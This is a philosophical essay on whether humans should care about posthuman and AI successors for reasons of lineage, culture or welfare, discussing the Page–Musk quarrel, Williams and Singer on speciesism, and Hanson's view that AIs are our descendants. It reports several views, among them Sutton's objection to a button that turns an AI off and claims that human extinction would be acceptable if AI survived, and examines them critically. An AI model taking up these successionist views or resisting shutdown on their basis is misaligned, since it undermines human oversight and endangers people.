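# Whether Posthuman Descendants Matter for Their Lineage, Their Art or the Goods They Realise

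## Three reasons to care about those who come after us

The ethics of posthuman descendants concerns why present people should care about beings who may live in the far future and could be very unlike us. Posthumans are future beings, biological or artificial, whose capacities or form lie well outside the present human range. A successor is any being or civilisation that holds the place humanity now holds, whether or not it descends from humans. The modern idea that machines could be our heirs comes from *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw humanity's "own artificial progeny" taking its place and carrying on its culture without it.

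Some people care about those who come after us because they will be our descendants. Others care because future beings may carry on human art and culture. Still others care only about the happiness, friendship, knowledge and other goods that future lives will contain. Nobody has to choose among these reasons for ordinary grandchildren, who are kin, grow up in something like our culture and can live well. Greatly altered humans and artificial minds might have only one of these features.

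### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The best-known argument on the subject took place in July 2015 at the Napa Valley birthday party of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, where Larry Page, co-founder and then chief executive of Google, called Musk a "specieist". In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), who was a guest, reports Page's view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if we let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about.

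Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, reports that Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe and said we should not let it go out. Page asked why consciousness would be any less valuable in a machine. When accused of bias towards his own species, Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Isaacson dates the exchange to 2013, which is probably a mistake, unless the two men had the same argument more than once. Tegmark, who was there, dates it to 18 July 2015. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), whose newspaper spoke to two of the guests, also give the year as 2015 in *Ego, fear and money*.

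Musk retold the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk told the court OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. In testimony printed in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also said that Page had told him the end of all humans would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. That detail deserves some caution because it comes from Musk alone, more than ten years later and in the middle of a lawsuit, and Tegmark's account of the night does not include it.

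The quarrel between Page and Musk was partly about risk, with Page the optimist and Musk the pessimist. But if they had agreed on every forecast, including that the machines would be conscious and would live splendidly after the last human had died, Page, on Isaacson's telling, would have had nothing left to regret. Musk's remark about the flicker of light would not have given him grounds for complaint either, because consciousness would survive. His remark about being pro-human would have, because someone who is pro-human minds the loss of humans even when something equally good replaces them.

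Page's position was no more consistent. Metz and colleagues report that Page expected humans to merge with machines, which suggests that some of us would live on in what follows, and that he also expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Tegmark adds that over dinner Page dismissed the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious as a red herring. This is hard to reconcile with the argument in Isaacson, because if consciousness is what makes a machine as valuable as a person, then whether the machine is conscious is about the most important thing to find out.

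More recent allies of Page mix their reasons too. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore relays an interview with Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton compared making AI to having children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. He also said that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their passing would be OK. The comparison to children appeals to a family tie, but the argument about the universe would apply just as well to machines that strangers had built on another planet.

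### Reasons that depend on whose they are

Philosophers describe this as the difference between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. An agent-neutral reason holds for everyone alike, while an agent-relative reason holds for a particular person or group because of their own ties. Suppose a mother can pay for one course of medical treatment, which would do the same amount of good for her daughter as for a child she has never met. She has an agent-neutral reason to pay because the treatment would relieve a child's suffering, and a passing stranger with the same money would have that reason too. She also has an agent-relative reason to help her daughter, which the stranger doesn't share, because the girl is her own child.

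The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a test for telling agent-relative reasons from agent-neutral ones, which goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The test is to state the reason as a general principle about any person *p* and check whether the condition mentions *p*. "If an act will make *p*'s child happy, then *p* has reason to promote it" is agent-relative because its condition does. "If an act will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote it" is agent-neutral.

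The second principle is still general, because it gives every parent a reason to favour their own child. The mother can consistently think that the stranger ought to put their own children first. So a person can be pro-human without believing that humans are better than anyone else. They can hold that humans have reason to favour humans and that intelligent machines, if there were any, would have the same kind of reason to favour machines. Page and Musk disagreed about whether species membership is a tie that supports such reasons, as parenthood seems to be.

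### Value for its own sake

Something has final value when it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Money has little or no final value, but most people would say that friendship has a good deal.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue in *A Distinction in Value* that a thing's final value can depend on more than what the thing is like in itself, so a perfect duplicate may be worth less than the original. People may value an original work of art for its own sake partly because it is the original. They may also value a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and an identical dress from the same workshop would not be a substitute. A sceptic can answer that the dress is only a means of connecting with someone one admires. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how an admirer came to value the dress, but this does not imply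 that the admirer values it as a useful object.

Descent from humans is also a fact about history and relations, so someone who values lineage (a chain of descent) can defend it in two ways. They can say that future people will be *ours*, which gives us an agent-relative reason to favour them that visiting aliens would not share. Or they can say that the continuation of the human line has final value, much as an original painting does, in which case the aliens should see some value in it too. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen show only that a claim of the second kind is possible. They do not try to show that human descent is valuable.

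A good deal of what has final value is good *for* someone. Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a good feature of the painting but is not good for the painting. Welfarists think that only well-being ultimately matters morally. Other philosophers think that a beautiful object adds something to the world beyond its benefit to those who look at it, and the art view is much easier to hold if they are right.

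Philosophers have also long disagreed about what well-being consists in. Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good for the one who lives it. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. An oyster that felt only faint enjoyment would therefore, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a human who had eighty very good years. Some hedonists accept this awkward consequence.

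A more famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. For the rest of your life, it would give you whatever experiences you most wanted, such as writing a great novel, and you wouldn't know that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, and they take this to show that more matters to them than how life feels from the inside. Hedonists can reply that we get more pleasure when we care about novels and friends for their own sake. We would therefore expect this reluctance even if hedonism were true, so it is weak evidence against hedonism.

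Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she actually wants. They also explain the refusal, since the person in the machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Objective list theory holds that several things, such as friendship, achievement and understanding, make a life good partly independently of whether the person wants or enjoys them. The usual complaint is that this is elitist, because it counts things as good for people who do not care for them. One compromise counts the items on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

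### Three futures

To see what the three reasons for caring imply, imagine that we can choose which of three futures comes about. The futures have equal populations, and we can ignore how each one arises. The welfare level measures how good each life is for the one who lives it, and a life at zero is neither good nor bad.

| | Who lives there | Art | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | Our genetic descendants, much altered | Nothing we would recognise as art | 50 |
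| Future B | Artificial minds formed on human works | Our music and literature, continued | 50 |
| Future C | Minds with no tie to us in body or culture | None that continues ours | 100 |

Someone who cares about biological lineage will favour A, though those who count artificial minds as descendants, as the economist Robin Hanson does, may not see why A should beat B. Someone who cares about art and culture will favour B. Someone who cares only about realised goods, meaning whatever makes lives or worlds good in themselves regardless of whose they are, will favour C. So will anyone who relies on the standard longtermist argument that there could be so many future lives that the good in them is our main concern.

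We can calculate how much the first two views have to claim. If we count welfare and give extra weight to that of our own descendants, A is better than C only if the weight is more than two. For B to be better than C, the survival of our music and literature must be worth more than 50 units of welfare for every mind alive. The total required rises with the population, so if the art has a fixed value, C will be better than B once the population is large enough. A defender of art can avoid this result by letting the art's value grow with the number who make and enjoy it, or by refusing to put art and welfare on one scale. Saying that music makes life better for those who hear it doesn't help, because the 50 units already include that benefit.

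How we picture life in Future C depends on which theory of well-being we accept. For a hedonist, the minds there might do nothing but feel intense pleasure, each in something like Nozick's experience machine. An objective list theorist would say that nobody reaches 100 that way, and that if C is at 100, its inhabitants must have friends, projects or an understanding of their world. A future at 100 could therefore be one that many readers would find bleak or one they might envy. The comparison also assumes that a single scale fits altered humans and alien minds. Most philosophers think that one account of well-being covers every being whose life can go well or badly, though some favour separate accounts for humans and other creatures.

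Most people probably find all three views somewhat appealing. We can check this by comparing futures that differ in only one respect. A with great music in it seems better than A as described. Nearly everyone would choose A at 100 over A at 50. If C were also at 50, many would choose A over C simply because the people in A are ours. Someone who holds the goods view can dismiss this last preference as a prejudice, but most who hold that view will have to admit they feel it.

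In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander can imagine stories that would put him on Page's side and others that would put him on Musk's. He could accept artificial successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and had some form of art, science and philosophy, even if we could not follow it. Yet even then he finds a "residual core of resistance", which he illustrates with an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone on Earth. The aliens may be more advanced than we are, but he would want humanity to win, and he bets that Page would too. As Alexander partly recognises, this example does not isolate loyalty to our own kind, because the aliens are murderers and people would fight human murderers just as hard. Isolating that loyalty would require an example in which the successors harm nobody.

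### Moral status, favouring and creating

Arguments about successors often conflate three questions. The first is whether a being has moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. An animal has moral status, for example, if its suffering gives us a reason to spare it regardless of the effects on anyone else. The second question is whether we have special reason to favour the being over others. The third is whether we should bring it into existence at all.

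People generally keep these reasons separate in family life. A mother who pays for her daughter's treatment does not think that another child matters less morally. A couple can decide against a third child without denying that the child would have had rights.

The moral status of artificial minds can even be a reason not to create them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. They think that if we do create systems that merit moral consideration, avoiding both dangers will be extremely hard. The most obvious way out is not to create such systems.

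The word "specieist" blurs the same distinctions. In Tegmark's account, it was a charge about moral status and meant treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon. Metz and colleagues explain it as favouring humans over the digital life of the future, which Musk cheerfully admitted to. A person can favour humans in this way without regarding silicon-based life as inferior. Deciding whether either charge is true would not settle whether anyone should build the machines, which was the practical question between the two men.

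None of the minds in Futures A, B and C exists yet, so choosing among the futures means choosing whom to bring into existence. The inhabitants of C would have moral status once they were alive. A defender of lineage can fully accept that, agree that we would owe them decent treatment if we met them, and still prefer A.

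## Valuing descendants as family and as fellow humans

In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends a preference for our own descendants against successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. She concedes that utilitarianism implies we should be content to be replaced by an AI that maximised value. She also agrees that a theory on which value requires biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own relatives.

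She prefers members of her family to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Her refusal to kill is weak evidence that the family tie itself matters to her, since most of us would not kill strangers for that purpose either. Her preference for relatives over similar people is better evidence, because the traits are alike and nobody is harmed, so only the tie can explain it.

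She would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, and she accepts very gradual change that each generation endorses. She doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to their own, but she does expect them to share her wish that the species continue. Loyalty to family can set neighbours against each other, whereas loyalty to humanity gives them a shared aim. Among humans, an agent-relative reason to favour humans can therefore serve nearly the same purpose as an agent-neutral one, and only a non-human would have grounds to complain.

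Panickssery describes the preference as hardwired by biology. One reader objected that biology had also given them a wish to hurt people who oppose them, which they worked hard to suppress. Even if we should suppress only the drives that sabotage our other aims, the reader's point was that favouring humans does conflict with another aim, increasing happiness in every kind of mind. The choice between Futures A and C is a clear case of that conflict. Parents also pass up a lot of good they could do for strangers, and few people blame them. But to defend them, we have to say what makes the tie to their children important, and feeling it isn't enough.

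### What makes kin special

In *Partiality* (2013), Simon Keller distinguishes three explanations of why we may favour those close to us. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* illustrates them with two burning houses, one with your parents inside and one with two strangers. You can save only one pair. You choose your parents, and someone asks why. You might say "because they are *my* parents", which points to your own life and projects. You might say "because they are my *parents*", which points to the relationship. Or you might say "because they are Mike and Jean". Other people may be just as valuable as Mike and Jean, but knowing these two lets you see their value and respond to it.

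These explanations have different implications for a descendant born in 3026. If partiality comes from our projects, someone devoted to keeping a family going has reason to care about her, but a cousin with no such project doesn't. If it comes from responding to particular individuals, nobody can yet favour her in the way you favour Mike and Jean, because nobody knows who she will be. If it comes from relationships, the answer depends on whether descent alone is the right kind of relationship.

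In *Family History* (2005), the philosopher David Velleman gives biological ties great weight. He objects to anonymous sperm and egg donation, which deliberately creates children who will never know one or both of their biological parents. He argues that much of our self-knowledge cannot be put into words. A woman may know that she is like *this*, just as she can recognise a family likeness that she cannot define. She learns little by looking inward, and she tends to pose in front of a mirror. But she can see in her parents, brothers and cousins how a temperament like hers looks from the outside, and what someone who has it can make of a life. Velleman thinks that a child who never meets such relatives lacks a basic good.

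Velleman also cares about ancestors he never met. His great-grandmother Golda signed his grandfather's London birth certificate with an x. She and her husband Nathan, a cabinetmaker, had come from the Russian Empire, and in the 1890s they moved on to New York. Three generations later, Velleman writes philosophy for a living and thinks of himself as having the "something better" they were looking for. He wonders whether he inherited their restlessness too. He admits that this is imaginative speculation, but thinks people use such stories to work out what their own characters and lives mean.

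Velleman's argument supports knowing one's ancestors better than it supports having descendants. It implies that if we create children, we should not cut them off from their relatives, but it does not imply that we should create any. He insists that a person who never exists suffers no evil. His argument does give us reason to leave the people of 3026 good records and not to sever them from their past. He thinks parents also learn about themselves from their biological children, but they have to meet the children to do so. Still, Nathan and Golda's journey seems to mean more because of what came of it, and we may hope that people in the far future, whom we will never meet, will make our own efforts mean more too.

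Another possibility is that descent matters for its own sake, whatever anyone learns from it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny grounds partiality in relationships that have final value, and he has examined the case of parents and children. If the biological tie had final value whether or not the relatives ever met, the tie to a remote descendant could have it too. This would be the most direct support for the lineage view. But even if the bond between parent and child has final value, a distant ancestor lacks most of what usually comes with that bond. A mother has brought a particular child into the world and is responsible for her, whereas nobody now living will have that relationship to a woman born in 3026.

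The philosopher Sally Haslanger, in *Family, Ancestry and Self* (2009), doubts that the biological tie is so important even between parents and children. She has two adopted children and has worked to build close relationships with their birth families, so she isn't hostile to biological kin. But she rejects Velleman's claim about what children need. She argues that children can also learn about themselves by seeing similarities with friends, adoptive relatives and characters in novels. A child must already know something about herself to tell who resembles her, and people are unreliable judges of resemblance. A friend once remarked that Haslanger's son Isaac looked a lot like her. The friend thought nobody had said so before because Isaac is Black and Haslanger is white.

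Haslanger also draws on research into adoption. Velleman cites a review estimating that about half of adopted people search for their birth parents at some point. In the studies Haslanger cites, adult adoptees' lives went much like those of their friends who were not adopted. Most of the differences were associated with searching. Adoptees who had searched for their birth relatives had lower self-esteem and more depression, though the researchers could not tell whether this was a cause or a result of the search. These findings are good evidence that people can live well without knowing their biological relatives. They do not show that such knowledge is worthless, and Haslanger agrees that it can be good.

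Haslanger thinks the importance of knowing one's genetic origins depends on culture, and she draws a comparison with an example from Adam Smith. A day labourer in eighteenth-century Europe needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. In a society that treats the biological family as the norm, an adopted child who lacks answers about her origins may be at a similar disadvantage. Haslanger would rather change the norm than insist that every family fit it. If she is right, there could be a society in 3026 in which nobody asks who their genetic ancestors were or is worse off for not knowing.

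Haslanger's argument suggests that most of what people credit to blood comes from a family's shared life. But nobody alive today will share a life with anyone born in 3026, so on this account our remote biological descendants have no more claim on us than the remote descendants of children we adopt. A chain of upbringing will connect us to both, since people pass on habits they learned from those who raised them. Still, a chain of relationships is not a relationship, just as a friend of a friend of a friend may be a complete stranger. A mother who loves her daughter will want the daughter's children to flourish, and so on down the line, but this is a rather indirect reason to care about the thirtieth generation.

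### Williams on the human prejudice

Loyalty to the species avoids this problem, because we already feel it towards people we have never met. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended it in his essay "The Human Prejudice", which *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs and defends.

Williams starts from the thought that the universe has no point of view. He rejects the older humanist belief that human beings hold a high place in the scheme of things, perhaps because God takes a special interest in them. He thinks there is no such scheme to make us either important or unimportant. Human beings still matter a great deal from our own point of view, and when we favour humans, we need only mean that they matter more to us.

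Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism, saying that "he's human" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that the two work differently in practice. Racists usually either give no reason for discriminating or invent a false one, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. But people openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason and feel no need to add to it. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like.

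We could add to this defence that humans have language and culture, but someone could then ask why these are better than the amazing things insects do. Williams thinks the answer is that we care about them because they are ours, so the defence relies on the same loyalty it was meant to support.

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for defending animals, thinks what matters is whether a being can suffer and whether it is a person, meaning that it is rational and aware of itself over time. Williams calls his opponent's view "personism" and asks in turn why those properties matter. If the answer is that we care about them, we care about being human too. If the answer is that they are simply better, Williams suspects that the critic still imagines that the universe itself favours some properties.

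Utilitarians often appeal here to an impartial observer who considers every creature's interests equally. Williams asks us to imagine being that observer. He thinks anyone who felt all the suffering in the world would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. In his view, our sympathy for animals is a human disposition that we can extend from our own point of view, without taking up the observer's.

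The essay ends by imagining visitors from space who are wiser and better than we are and who, after studying us, conclude that the world would improve without our prejudices, or without us. In one version they would painlessly remove those prejudices along with some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams doubts that a personist could object, because by personist standards the wish to resist might be just another self-serving bias. Everyone else can resist out of loyalty, which is a familiar reason. Williams compares our position to that of a people defending its culture against a group that means to dominate or absorb it. He knows that such loyalties have produced a great deal of lying and violence, but he thinks loyalty to one's species is a perfectly intelligible ethical idea. In his view, once the visitors have made their case, the only question left is which side we are on.

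### Singer, Savulescu and the replies to them

Singer replies, in a passage Grau quotes, that he is "on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge would ever find that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, he would want us to overcome the tribal instinct and accept the verdict. Grau admires his candour. Williams presents collaboration with the visitors as an absurd result that should make us doubt personism, while Singer accepts that morality would require it in that case.

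Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu think Williams's impartial observer is a caricature because it feels only suffering. An observer who also felt the world's happiness might be glad that the world exists. Grau replies that the pleasures could not console a sane and decent person who felt all the suffering. He may well be right, but this shows only that no human could bear to be the observer. We can compare two hospital budgets by the suffering each would prevent without feeling any of the pain. I therefore put little weight on this part of Williams's argument.

 

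Savulescu also attacks the contrast with racism. Racists could treat race as a basic reason, without rationalising it, and their racism would be no better. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices actually work, and that Williams admitted the difference does not prove loyalty to humans innocent. That is a fair reading, but it leaves the comparison with racism largely unanswered. Savulescu, Jonathan Pugh and Guy Kahane develop the objection in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. They suggest that we have never had to justify favouring humans because only humans can understand the claim, whereas women and Black people could always ask why they counted for less. Williams could use this to explain why we offer animals no justification, but the explanation would not cover posthumans, who could also ask for one.

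According to Savulescu, species membership is also arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. If we discovered that half of the people around us were made of silicon, we probably wouldn't be very bothered, which suggests that biology was never what we cared about. Grau agrees about the biology, but says that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and already carries moral weight, and that we would go on counting our silicon neighbours as human. This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it is awkward for a defender of biological lineage, because if silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, genetic descent is not necessary for being human in that sense.

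Savulescu thinks that disconnecting the feeding tubes of patients who will never regain consciousness shows that we value persons and not humans as such. Grau doubts that doing so means we place no value on their lives, and he borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who points out that we do not eat our dead. A human corpse has no interests and cannot reason, yet nearly everyone thinks it calls for some respect. Diamond's example shows that some of our moral judgments rely on the idea of a human being, which the idea of a person cannot easily replace. It does not show how much this should count when the interests of other beings are at stake, and Grau says he has not tried to settle that.

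Another complaint is that Williams demands more of his opponents than of his own side. The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* observe that humans also judge from a human point of view when they conclude that humans are *not* more important. So Singer need not appeal to the universe's point of view. He can start from the badness of suffering, as Williams starts from loyalty, and ask which starting point survives reflection. Williams's argument about the cosmos therefore favours neither position, since neither loyalty to humans nor impartiality needs a cosmic justification.

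Kieran Setiya defends a related view in "Humanism" (2018). He argues that we have a reason to care about human beings that does not apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. On his view, this is equally true of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, whom personism has trouble including. The view would appeal to unaltered humans living among far more capable posthumans, because their standing would not depend on their abilities. But it doesn't by itself settle whether posthumans would have the same standing, since we would first have to decide whether they were still human.

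### Loyalty to altered humans

Savulescu has also helped to develop what he considers a better version of Williams's idea. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu begin *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016) by changing who is in the burning building. If we heard that the humans inside were permanently unconscious, we would feel much less pressure to send every available fire engine. If we had to choose between one such human and a kindly extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, they think we should save the extraterrestrial. Williams's example moved us mostly because we assumed there were persons inside.

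They find it plausible that we may save a human person rather than the extraterrestrial. Personhood cannot explain this, because both are persons, so some partiality towards humans may be justified after all. To distinguish this partiality from racism, they need to show that it rests on a valuable relationship, like favouring a brother and unlike favouring one's own race.

For this, Pugh and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Thomas Hurka's defence of favouring fellow citizens. Hurka thinks that a tie between people justifies partiality when they share a history that has produced something good. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but it is an evil one and gives him no reason to favour them. A perfect copy of your wife would have all her good qualities but no history with you, so you would not have the same tie to her. Pugh and colleagues suggest that humans share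 a biological and cultural history in which we developed the capacities that make us persons. Chimpanzees took part in the earlier stages of that history, but not in the stage when those capacities developed. Human history has also produced science, art and a good deal of welfare, along with its horrors.

This argument works better for remote descendants than the arguments from family. None of us took part in the origin of language, and we belong to the history of our species only because we inherited it. People in 3026 could inherit that history from us in the same way, without anyone alive today having to meet them.

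The partiality it supports is weak, however. Pugh and colleagues treat it as a reason that applies only once we have met our stricter duties to persons of every kind. They cite the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that even if species membership did matter, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. Even if that meant ten per cent more, it would fall far short of the factor of two that Future A needs to beat Future C. In a companion paper, the same three philosophers go further and allow that we might save humanity and let a more valuable alien civilisation perish, much as a parent may put family first, though only "up to a point".

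The same paper gives a reason why even weak partiality might matter more in choosing among futures than in a fire. If we save the human from the burning building, the extraterrestrial will die. But nobody is harmed by never coming into existence, so if we decline to create superior posthumans, we do not sacrifice anyone's interests to ours. Partiality could then be enough to justify keeping humanity as it is, even if changing it would be impartially better. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks we have strong reasons to create happy lives, because on that view the welfare in C counts even if its absence would harm nobody.

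Partiality of this kind also provides a weaker case against human enhancement than its conservative supporters might hope. Longer lives would preserve many of the abilities we value, and people who cooperated better could pursue human projects more successfully. Both changes seem compatible with loyalty to humanity, and lifespans have risen sharply over the past century without making us strangers to our ancestors. According to the companion paper, the objection is more plausible against sudden, radical changes that would break the shared history, but the paper gives no clear test of when that happens. Pugh and colleagues also admit that some leading defenders of partiality doubt whether we can be partial to humanity as a whole.

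Someone loyal to family and someone loyal to humanity can therefore judge Future A differently. Its inhabitants are our genetic descendants, which is enough for someone who cares only about bloodlines. But they make nothing we would recognise as art, and little of our common history might remain in their lives if a single generation of engineers had redesigned them. Someone loyal to humanity would want to know how they came to be so different before deciding whether they were still on our side.

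## Whether artificial minds count as our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who care about lineage should also care about artificial minds, because those minds will be our descendants. He calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, whose title borrows Moravec's phrase.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson expects evolved creatures to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even very similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people fear AI because the thought of strange and powerful minds triggers their wariness of rivals. He considers this a mistake, because human-level AIs are not here competing with us and will exist only if we make them. He thinks we should instead view them with the indulgence we show descendants.

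In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. When things tend to cause similar things that have the same tendency, the later things are descendants of the earlier ones. This can happen through DNA or culture, so a person who picks up your habits is your descendant in this sense, even without inheriting your DNA. Hanson thinks that culture has driven most human evolution for many hundreds of thousands of years. He extends the word "genes" to cover whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants.

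He then argues that AIs inherit our culture. We want them to live and work among us, so we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, love, art, law and liberty. When AIs build better AIs, they will tend to pass these on. He concludes that AIs are our descendants and that we should indulge them.

Hanson accepts that his definition covers some odd cases. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, but poor ones, because they share very few features with you and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that copies itself also starts a lineage, which will probably die out soon, though a virus that could alter its copies might last longer. A novel resembles its author in some ways and may lead its readers to write similar novels, so those readers and their books are the author's descendants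 too, although novels depend on people to reproduce them.

Nearly everything we do has descendants of this kind, so Hanson needs a way to rank them. He thinks the ones most worth indulging inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs do very well on these criteria. They are absorbing nearly all of our culture that they can, and he regards DNA as a temporary way of encoding behaviour.

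The criteria are less favourable to AI than Hanson suggests. An AI that drove humans to extinction would do about as much harm to our other descendants as anything could, so his own ranking gives us a reason to guard against it. A lineage that would spread in almost any circumstances also doesn't need much support. Perhaps he means that we should help where our help makes the most difference. But then our grandchildren, who inherit both our genes and our culture and may struggle to compete with machines, look like strong candidates for that help.

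### Which lineage, and why care about it

The most important objection is that Hanson conflates two lineages, one genetic and one cultural. On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) makes this objection in terms of memes, units of culture such as tunes and ideas that spread by copying. AIs will probably inherit our memes, but not our DNA unless someone makes a considerable effort to preserve it. If machines replaced us, the cultural lineage could continue while the genetic one ended. People who object to this on behalf of their biological descendants are siding with one lineage against the other, which is not an evolutionary mistake.

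Genetic and cultural lineages already compete. *On Memetics* attributes falling birth rates largely to culture, since resources that people spend on learning and spreading ideas are not available for raising children. A scholar with hundreds of students and no children has passed on her ideas but not her genes. Calling the students her descendants doesn't settle whether she should mind having no children.

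The blog's other example, that Hanson's definition would count the gut bacteria we excrete as our descendants, is weaker because Hanson can answer that bacteria, like pebbles, share few of our features. But that answer depends on which features we count, and a woman who wants her family line to continue may count different ones from a composer who wants people to keep playing her music.

Hanson uses an analogy to argue that it is too early to take sides. He imagines someone who wants to forbid anyone to leave Earth, because people in space will eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. He replies that until space people exist, evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant, though he allows an exception for those who expect their personal descendants to be less well suited to space. A similar exception would cover many people's worries about AI,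 because AIs, unlike space people, would be nobody's biological children. Hanson accuses people with these worries of favouring the present generation over later ones, but someone who expects their grandchildren to lose out to machines is favouring some members of a later generation over others.

Several of Hanson's readers object to his calling AIs "descendants", because biologists normally use the word for offspring by DNA. He could drop the word and keep the argument. Another reader of Overcoming Bias raises the more serious objection that he hasn't explained why we should *care* about AI descendants. People cared about their children and grandchildren before anyone applied the term to machines, and applying it to machines doesn't by itself extend that concern to them. Evidence that animals indulge their young is not evidence that they indulge whatever copies their behaviour. Another reader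 suggests that advanced AIs might trigger our fear of predators more strongly than any grandparental feeling.

Hanson also says that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation. A reader of Overcoming Bias replies with the example of the therapsids, the extinct group from which mammals evolved. It is hard to see why even an unusually far-sighted therapsid should have cared whether there would be mice in 200 million years, or been upset if a mouse-like descendant of a lizard had taken their place. The example is good because natural selection has no opinions and the therapsid would gain nothing from its "approval".

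Still, people sometimes have parental feelings for their cultural heirs. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, describes a famous author whose own child is antagonistic and disappointing, while strangers write to say that the author's books have changed their lives. The author may well feel more affection for these "memetic children". This example supports Hanson better than his definition does, because it starts from something people care about. But the strangers read the books and wrote to the author, and most people have no such tie to an AI that a company trained on their old forum posts along with everyone else's.

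The inheritance might also not last long. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that he expects the cultures of digital minds to evolve quickly away from human culture. One reader concludes that if AIs compete hard for resources, they will keep friendship and laughter only as long as these help them compete. Even if the first generation resembled us, the tenth might not. In reply to a similar worry, someone who appears to be Hanson argues that we already accept that our biological descendants won't share our values, so we shouldn't be pickier about digital ones.

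The reader who had raised that worry answered that human emotions limit how far human cultures can stray, and that nothing similar limits digital minds by default. A hunter-gatherer shown the modern world would find much of it incomprehensible, but would recognise families, love and beauty. If they were shown a future of empty, spotless houses, which minds that cared only about cleaning might produce, they would find nothing to care about. The example shows that accepting some change in our descendants doesn't commit us to accepting every change, though it doesn't show that AIs will turn out like this. Hanson should agree, since he thinks descendants are more worth indulging when they inherit more from us.

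### Whether fear of AI is a prejudice

Hanson thinks the disagreement is mainly about attitude. Some people "other" the AIs more, he says, which means seeing them as outsiders to fear and control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
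2. In fact, neither of these things is true.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Hanson argues that AIs will be more like us than people who worry about AI expect, because people will design them to fill human roles and because laws and social incentives will restrain them. He also argues that future humans will be less like us than those people expect. Human values have changed dramatically in the past, and he attributes this mostly to competition and economic change, and little of it to rational reflection.

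Carlsmith thinks the first of these arguments reaches its conclusion too quickly. A machine can fit into the human economy without having human values, and laws that protect humans might not hold once AIs have most of the power. He adds that fearing someone different isn't always prejudice. For example, it's fine to fear Bob if he likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power. The people most worried about AI aren't generally prejudiced against silicon, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, doesn't care what a mind is made of, and people like him are mostly happy to care about the welfare of AIs.

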